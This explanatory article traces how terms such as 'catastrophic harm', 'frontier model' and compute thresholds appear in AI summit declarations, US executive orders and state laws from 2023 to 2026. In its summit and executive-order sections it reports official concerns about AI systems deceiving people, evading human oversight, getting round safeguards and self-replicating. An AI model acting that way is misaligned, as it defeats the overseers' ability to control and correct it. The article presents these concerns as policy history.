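# Catastrophic-risk terms in AI laws and official government texts since 2023

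## The terms before governments adopted them

Catastrophic-risk terms are the words governments use in official texts on artificial intelligence (AI) to describe its largest possible harms and the systems that might cause them. The best known are "catastrophic harm", "systemic risk", "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". Before 2023, researchers, advocacy groups and companies were the main users of these terms in discussions of AI, although "systemic risk" was used earlier in financial and platform law. From late 2023, governments wrote the terms into an international declaration, a US presidential order, a European Union regulation and several American state laws. Some of the terms now determine which companies must publish safety plans or report accidents. Since 2024, many of the same governments have put more weight on growth and on leading in AI, which raises the question of whether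 they still use these terms.

### Kinds of official text

How much a term matters depends first on the kind of text that contains it. A declaration is a joint statement of views and places no legal duty on the governments that sign it. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warns of "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a successor can cancel it the same way, but it can rely only on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the president. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the main US executive order on AI.

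A bill is a proposed law that normally becomes a statute when the legislature passes it and the president or governor signs it. A statute binds people until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, has comparable force in every member state. Legislatures also pass resolutions, which record an opinion and are usually not binding.

Even in a statute, only the part lawyers call the operative text creates duties, powers or penalties. Other parts include preambles, recitals (the EU's numbered version of a preamble) and findings, in which American legislators explain why they are acting. A judge may use a finding to interpret an unclear provision, but nobody can violate one. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a state AI bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the findings one line and the definitions and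 duties several pages.

The wording of a definition sets the scope of any duty that uses the defined term. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and under the law a loss in the value of shares is not property damage. Developers therefore have no duty under that term to plan for a stock-market fall.

### Foundation models and compute thresholds

Most of the laws concern foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. The most familiar are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to predict the next fragment of text, and the trained models can translate, summarise and write code. A model that only generates music has a much narrower range of tasks.

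In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues took their definition of a foundation model from an earlier report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They doubted that the definition would work in law, because "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks are vague. California's SB 53 nevertheless defines a foundation model in much the same way, by its broad data set, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

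They also added a countable measure, training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a computer's speed in operations per second. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

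Two totals recur in the laws, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the second ten times the first. The training times in the table below assume, for illustration, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. The costs are scaled from a footnote in which Anderljung and colleagues put 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. The figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations reproduced in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024).

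| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on the assumed chips | About 12 days | About 116 days |
| Computing cost at 2023 prices | Roughly $10 million | Roughly $100 million |
| GPT-4's estimated compute | 2.2 times the threshold | 22% of the threshold |
| Main legal use | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110; California, New York and Illinois laws |

The choice of threshold determined whether a rule covered models already in use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimated that the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra were above 10^25. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. By these estimates, the European threshold covered several models from 2023 and early 2024, while the American one was aimed at their successors.

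Compute is a stand-in for what legislators care about. Epoch AI considers it a useful one, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmark tests. Anderljung and colleagues also noted that the number is simple and objective, that a developer can calculate it before training begins, and that only a developer with a lot of money will reach a compute threshold. But they expected models under a fixed threshold to become more likely to be dangerous, because as algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. A threshold also leaves a gap for openly released models, since someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it further.

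*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary, argues that efficient training methods are weakening the link between compute and capability, and notes that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their compute totals. Laws that require developers to calculate their own totals partly address the disclosure problem, but not the efficiency problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an initial filter and discusses capability tests and risk estimates as alternative metrics.

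*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, proposes a ceiling of 10^27 operations for any training run. If a small model is trained on a larger model's output, its total includes the compute used for the larger model.

### Extinction and the frontier in 2023

The best-known public statement of the worry came on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The statement's brevity helped to attract signatures but gave legislators little to draft from, since it did not define the risk,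 describe the dangerous systems or specify who should do what.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, supplied much of what the sentence lacked. Its 24 authors came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from universities and think tanks; a note on the first page warns that not every author endorses every claim. They defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have dangerous capabilities, sufficient for severe risks to public safety. Their examples were:

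- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each individual;
- offensive cyber capabilities that could cause "catastrophic harm";
- evading human control through deception.

The word "could" matters in the definition because it lets rules apply before anyone knows whether the next model has such capabilities. The paper took the view that no model of the time had them. It gave three reasons for acting early: dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly through open release or theft. It argued for safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

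"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for regulation. A regulator would have to assess a model's dangers to find out whether the rules requiring that assessment applied to it. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for instance as models that use more training compute than any already deployed. An appendix offers a cruder option, which is to exempt every model below a compute threshold, and gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. The same number appeared in Executive Order 14110 a few months later. This suggests that the White House may have taken the figure from the paper, but does not establish it.

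Industry produced its own definition in the same month. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety (Anthropic, 2023). In *Frontier Model Forum*, published by Google, the companies defined frontier models as large, versatile systems whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". The definition does not require a model to be dangerous. It is also awkward if taken literally, because a model no longer qualifies once it is itself one of the most advanced existing models.

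The Frontier Model Forum has since changed its test. *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could join. A membership definition can change like this with little disruption, but if a statute used this one, developers would have to check their rivals' release dates to learn whether the law applied to them.

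Politicians began using the word "frontier" before they had defined it. In autumn 2023, California state senator Scott Wiener outlined a safety framework for "frontier" models in Senate Bill 294. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that he had not proposed a definition, and it cited the Forum's definition for guidance.

### Earlier uses in American law

California's legislators had endorsed the language of catastrophic risk by 2018, so it was not new to official texts in 2023. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution filed on 7 September 2018, expressed support for a list of principles drawn up in 2017. A later resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), sets out the list, and principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation against AI's "catastrophic or existential risks". The California Assembly Committee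 on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the two resolutions as virtually identical. Neither could bind a developer. When the first passed, Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed it in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) as help towards "a framework of shared values".

Congress went further in 2022 and created duties. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) was a bill by Rob Portman, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties. A committee rewrote it and sent it to the full Senate on 13 December, but LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as having died in the chamber. Its substance became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which President Biden signed on 23 December, as Will Thomas reported for the American Institute of Physics.

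The definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The Senate bill's wording was "harm, set back, or destroy", but Congress dropped "destroy". It also changed the definition of a companion term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". The bill required grave harm to civilisation or human extinction. The statute kept the word "existential" in the term but set a much lower threshold, under which "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" is enough.

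Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, with a report due within a year and another every ten years. The statute does not name AI among its examples, which include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and, last, "emerging technologies". The resulting assessment, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covered AI as one of six threats. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) dated the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the statutory deadline.

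California legislators had already applied these terms to AI, but had not created any duties. Congress had created duties in laws that did not name AI. Neither had yet required anything of the companies that build the models.

### The turn to competitiveness

The political setting changed within about five months. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's bill on catastrophic harms from frontier models. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. At the Paris AI summit on 10 and 11 February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

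Three tests help to decide whether a term outlasted this shift. One is whether the text containing it still has legal effect. The revoked executive order does not. This test is of little use for declarations, because governments rarely repeal documents that never bound them.

Another test is whether drafters copied the term into texts written after January 2025. Copying can keep a term in use after the text that introduced it is no longer in force. The 10^26 threshold dropped out of federal policy when the executive order was revoked, but it was in the version of SB 53 that California's legislators considered in September 2025.

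The strictest test is whether duties still depend on the term, meaning that deleting the term from the law would free someone from an obligation. A phrase that remains only in findings or a preamble fails this test, however often politicians repeat it.

A definition can stay in force and impose duties without being copied into later bills. The 2022 definitions of catastrophic and existential risk were still in the U.S. Code as issued in June 2025, and officials must still report to Congress every ten years. SB 53, however, sets its own threshold for "catastrophic risk": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That is far below the 2022 threshold of a setback to human civilisation.

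## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit texts that followed

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the countries attending to sign a common position on the dangers of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could do "catastrophic" harm. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced at least one joint text. Many of the same governments signed several of these texts, which therefore show fairly precisely when those governments stopped using particular words.

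### The wording of the declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has most of its extreme-risk language in the fourth of its ten paragraphs. The earlier paragraphs cover the benefits of AI and more familiar problems, such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. The fourth is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

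The Frontier Model Forum's definition from that July had covered only models that went beyond the most advanced existing ones. By adding "match", the governments included the leading models themselves. The word "today's" is harder to interpret. If it refers to November 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it means the current date, a model stops being covered once enough better ones appear. A statute would have to resolve this, probably with a number, but the declaration has no compute threshold and nobody needs to work out whether it applies to them.

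The definition also covers "narrow AI" systems, which are built for one kind of task, if they could have harmful capabilities. A program that only designs proteins might qualify. The later American state laws apply only to foundation models, so they exclude such systems.

In its best-known sentence, near the end of the same paragraph, the declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the models' "most significant capabilities". It does not define "catastrophic", so a government could have signed with the civilisation-wide scale of the 2022 American statute in mind, or with something closer to the far lower threshold that SB 53 later set.

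The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They attributed the substantial risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people intended. They agreed that these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict.

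The Bletchley Declaration made few demands. It said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments themselves planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies in each country. They accepted that those policies might differ. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the text that introduced "catastrophic" harm also reflected concern about holding back industry.

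The list of signatories was the declaration's main achievement. China signed, as did the United States and the rest of the G7, along with India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### Changes from the October draft

An earlier version shows what the governments negotiated over. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report, describes a draft dated 16 October that was circulating among the countries due to attend. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The table compares the phrases Bloomberg quoted with the final text.

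| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Rank of misuse and control risks | "The most significant" of the frontier risks | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
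| What developers answer for | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |
| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |

The sentence on catastrophic harm changed little between the draft and the final version. The governments replaced "significant" with "serious", which is, if anything, a stronger description of harm, and kept both "catastrophic" and "either deliberate or unintentional". Later in the sentence, they replaced "dangerous" with "significant" to describe the models' capabilities. A capability can be significant without being dangerous, so the final version makes a milder claim about the models. The practical difference is small, since the sentence still attributes the harm to those capabilities.

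The word "dangerous" does not appear in the final declaration, but the press release that Britain issued on the first day of the summit still used it. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" when summarising a passage that by then read "potentially harmful". The press office may have been working from an older version, or British ministers may have preferred the blunter word.

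The main concession was in the passage on control, which changed far more than the "catastrophic" sentence. The draft described AI systems trying to gain influence at the expense of the people supervising them. The final wording could equally cover that scenario or an ordinary malfunction. The draft also ranked misuse and loss of control above the other frontier risks, but the final text has no ranking.

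Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted the agreed approach to match the EU's own legislation, including its coverage of advanced systems that escape control. They wrote before the last round of negotiation, so their report cannot show who asked for the weaker passage.

### From "catastrophic" to "severe" in Seoul

The next table shows where four terms appear in the official texts of all four summits. None of the texts contains the phrase "loss of control", so the last column counts any wording about AI systems escaping human control or oversight. The Bletchley paragraphs are unnumbered in the original, so their numbers here are counted from the top.

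| Text | Signatories | "Frontier" | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Paragraphs 4, 5 and 7–10 | Paragraph 4 | No | Paragraphs 4 and 7 |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Clause 3 | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Clauses 1.1–1.5, W2 and W3 | No | Clauses 1.2–1.4 and W3 | Clause 1.4 |
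| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No | No | No | No |

The word "catastrophic" disappeared first and was missing from the Seoul texts less than seven months after Bletchley. Joe Biden was still US president, Sunak was still British prime minister, and Newsom would not veto SB 1047 for another four months. The later turn to competitiveness therefore cannot explain the word's absence.

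Ministers at Seoul wrote of "severe risks" instead. The term is weaker, but they described the risks in much more detail. Clause 1.3 of the Ministerial Statement, as reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The governments at Bletchley had named only the field of biotechnology. But the ministers did not list cyberattacks or disinformation among their examples of severe risk.

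Clause 1.4 concerns a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating or adapting without human permission. "Propensity" means a tendency to do something, not just the ability. By including it, the ministers came closer to the October draft, which described systems that "may seek" influence, than the governments had in the final Bletchley text. The official language on loss of control therefore became more explicit, although the ministers' statement left out "catastrophic".

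The ministers did not define "severe" either, but in clause W3 they said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. The statement issued in France contains no thresholds. Agreed thresholds would have given governments a shared international meaning for "severe", much as the American state laws now have numerical ones.

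Ten national leaders and the EU had signed the shorter Seoul Declaration the day before the ministers met. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and uses "frontier" only in clause 3, on the responsibility of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. Two other Bletchley signatories, Brazil and Ireland, also did not sign the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories.

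### The Paris statement

France called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The joint statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and cooperation between international bodies. "Safe" and "secure" appear in lists of desirable qualities alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The fifth of its six clauses contains praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, and mentions "the voluntary commitments launched there". It also contains a promise of further work on one specific danger, the risk to "information integrity". The statement contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or systems that evade control.

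The dates do not fit well with the idea that the new American administration caused this. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, the first of these before Trump took office. It submitted the final version on 4 February, a week before the American vice president spoke in Paris. The Council's note also describes a summit with a broader scope than the previous two, covering public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The French organisers may have avoided some words in the hope of an American signature, but their choice of agenda is a simpler and better documented explanation.

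### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the summit, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His subject was "AI opportunity". The transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), sets out four aims for the administration:

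- keeping American AI technology the world standard;
- avoiding "excessive regulation" that could kill the industry as it was taking off;
- keeping AI free of "ideological bias";
- using AI to create jobs for American workers.

His most quoted line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He also argued that established companies are the ones who most often demand safety rules, and that governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or those companies. This objection applies directly to the terms discussed here, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all helped to define "frontier" models in 2023. It does not show that the definitions were wrong, and a rule can benefit both the public and an established company.

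Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from obtaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The threat in that passage was hostile states acquiring the technology, while Bletchley's signatories had also worried about the models themselves, whoever built them. Vance also used the word "frontier" hopefully, urging European governments to look to "this new frontier with optimism".

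The United States did not sign the statement and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to say why. Vance's speech is therefore the best guide to American thinking, though it was not an official explanation. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, described the speech as a list of American reservations, including the cost to smaller companies of complying with EU rules on online content and privacy.

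A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reported that Downing Street denied Britain was following Washington. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same two reasons in reply to a question in the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

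The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing, since Vance wanted less attention to safety while Britain wanted more on security. The British complaint is accurate in that the statement does not mention national security. It also suited the government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days later. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

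Some of the strongest criticism of the Paris declaration came from people who wanted governments to say more about extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, calling the declaration vague and unambitious, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of a government's views on catastrophic risk. China, France, Germany, Japan and Canada all signed a text that did not mention the subject.

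### The New Delhi declaration

India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI, with sections on access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills, energy efficiency, social empowerment, and "secure and trusted AI".

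*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, omits more than the Paris text. It does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", or mention the earlier summits by name. Governments at Bletchley had agreed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In a similar sentence at New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The remedies in that sentence include "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation".

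The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version, so none of this came from last-minute bargaining at the summit.

The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. Britain's decision is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to endorse the Paris text, because the later text is no clearer on global governance and no more demanding on national security. Washington may have cared more that the New Delhi text omits the commitment, reaffirmed in Paris, to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. Its preamble also refers to "respecting national sovereignty", and endorsing it requires little of the United States or Britain.

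### The influence of texts that bind nobody

None of these texts imposes a legal duty on any government or company. The Commission told the Council that the statements from the Paris summit would be a "non-binding instrument", and the New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The Bletchley Declaration records what the governments resolved, affirmed and encouraged, but it created no body to check compliance.

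The texts could still set an agenda. Before Bletchley, Britain had proposed a panel of academics from different countries to write an annual report on the science of AI safety. By May 2024 the panel had published an interim report, and ministers at Seoul agreed to work together on further reports. Leaders at Seoul also welcomed the creation of government AI safety institutes and said they wanted to link them in a network. The New Delhi declaration also sets an agenda, but with different priorities. It highlights voluntary platforms, such as a shared collection of successful uses of AI.

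The summit texts could also supply wording for others to use. Leaders at Seoul noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France, according to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a comparable framework, although the resemblance does not prove that legislators took the idea from Seoul. New organisations were still joining the commitments when governments had stopped using the language themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

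## US presidential texts from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no duties, the order required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His texts have presented AI mainly as a race that the United States must win. Since June 2026 they have also covered some of the dangers listed in Biden's order, usually as security issues.

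### The definition of "dual-use foundation model"

Biden's term for a potentially dangerous system was "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets five conditions. The developer must have trained the model on broad data, and generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learns from raw material without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It must be applicable in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples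 of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The list follows the words "such as", so it does not exclude other dangers. It resembles the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published three months earlier, but leaves out persuasive disinformation. Biden's order instead mentions disinformation in its opening section, alongside fraud and bias, as a harm that irresponsible use of AI could make worse.

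A model with safeguards can still meet the definition. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents would qualify if the underlying model could give an expert answer. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can alter them.

The definition includes no measure of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The word "serious" also sets a lower threshold than "catastrophic", the word governments used when they warned of harm at Bletchley two days later.

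### Reporting duties and thresholds

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require continuing reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or that showed an intent to develop them. Each company had to describe:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how it protected them;
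- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws, and what it had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "self-replication or propagation". Self-replication, in which a model copies itself, is a form of loss of control that the definition does not mention.

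These provisions required disclosure only. A company with alarming test results had to report them, but could still release the model.

The order left the technical conditions for reporting to the Secretary and set temporary thresholds that applied in the meantime. The last column below assumes 2023 prices and 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, as in the earlier comparison of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

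| What triggered a report | Temporary threshold | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training any model | More than 10^26 operations | About 116 days, at roughly $100 million |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Under three hours, at roughly $100,000 |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster in one data centre | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Ten times the assumed speed, or about 12 days to reach 10^26 at full speed |

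Biological sequence data means material such as the genetic code of a virus or the chain of building blocks in a protein. The order does not explain why the threshold for these models is a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that they are much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them.

Such a model might not meet the written definition, since it may have too few parameters and too narrow a range of uses. But the temporary rule applied to "any model" above the compute threshold. On a plain reading, the duty to report therefore depended on compute, regardless of the definition's danger criteria. This avoided a problem that Anderljung and colleagues had identified: a regulator would have to assess a model's dangers before knowing whether the rules covered it.

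The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own test, a model met that description if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the threshold in the table.

### The Defense Production Act and the revocation

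For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Act is largely about supply, and the drafters evidently fitted a safety measure to its language by giving the reports' aim as "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The cloud provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

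Because the duties came from an executive order, Trump could end them with another. He did so on his first day in office with Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The revocation of Biden's order ended its definition of "dual-use foundation model", its temporary thresholds, and its instructions to collect reports and propose rules for cloud companies. The revocation left statutes unchanged, including the one that contains the federal definition of artificial intelligence. Biden's order had used that definition, and Trump used it in a 2026 order.

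### "Leadership" and "dominance" in 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, and the Federal Register (2025) published it eight days later. The title presents earlier policy as an obstacle. In December, in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described that policy as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He credited Executive Order 14179 with revoking it, although Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January.

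The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes it as a strategy for keeping American dominance, in which winning the AI race is an economic and national-security imperative. In his introduction, Trump wrote of "a new frontier of scientific discovery", using "frontier" as a metaphor, not as a term for a class of models. The plan also discusses the risks of frontier models, so the subject remained part of federal policy.

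An order issued the same month on technology exports used "frontier" in a more technical way. According to the text in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the United States had to lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and secure its "continued technological dominance". The order used the word for capabilities the country should have more of, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* had used it in 2023 to single out models that might need regulation.

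The meaning of "security" also changed. Under Biden's definition the model itself could threaten security, whereas in the 2025 texts the threat is mostly that another country will get ahead. Executive Order 14365 opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains".

That order targeted state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the definitions in California's statute did not change. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

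### "Covered frontier models" in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a federal category for powerful models called "covered frontier model". Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute threshold. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. The director must consult other officials first. Biden's order gave the equivalent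 decision to the Commerce Department.

A capability test can identify an efficiently trained model that is good at hacking but falls below a fixed compute threshold. Under the 2026 order, however, a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered instead of counting training operations, and the public cannot examine the test.

On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had developed under the order. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier systems.

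Participation is voluntary. Developers that take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order did not require a licence either, but it did require reports. Because the new scheme is voluntary, Trump did not need the Defense Production Act to create it.

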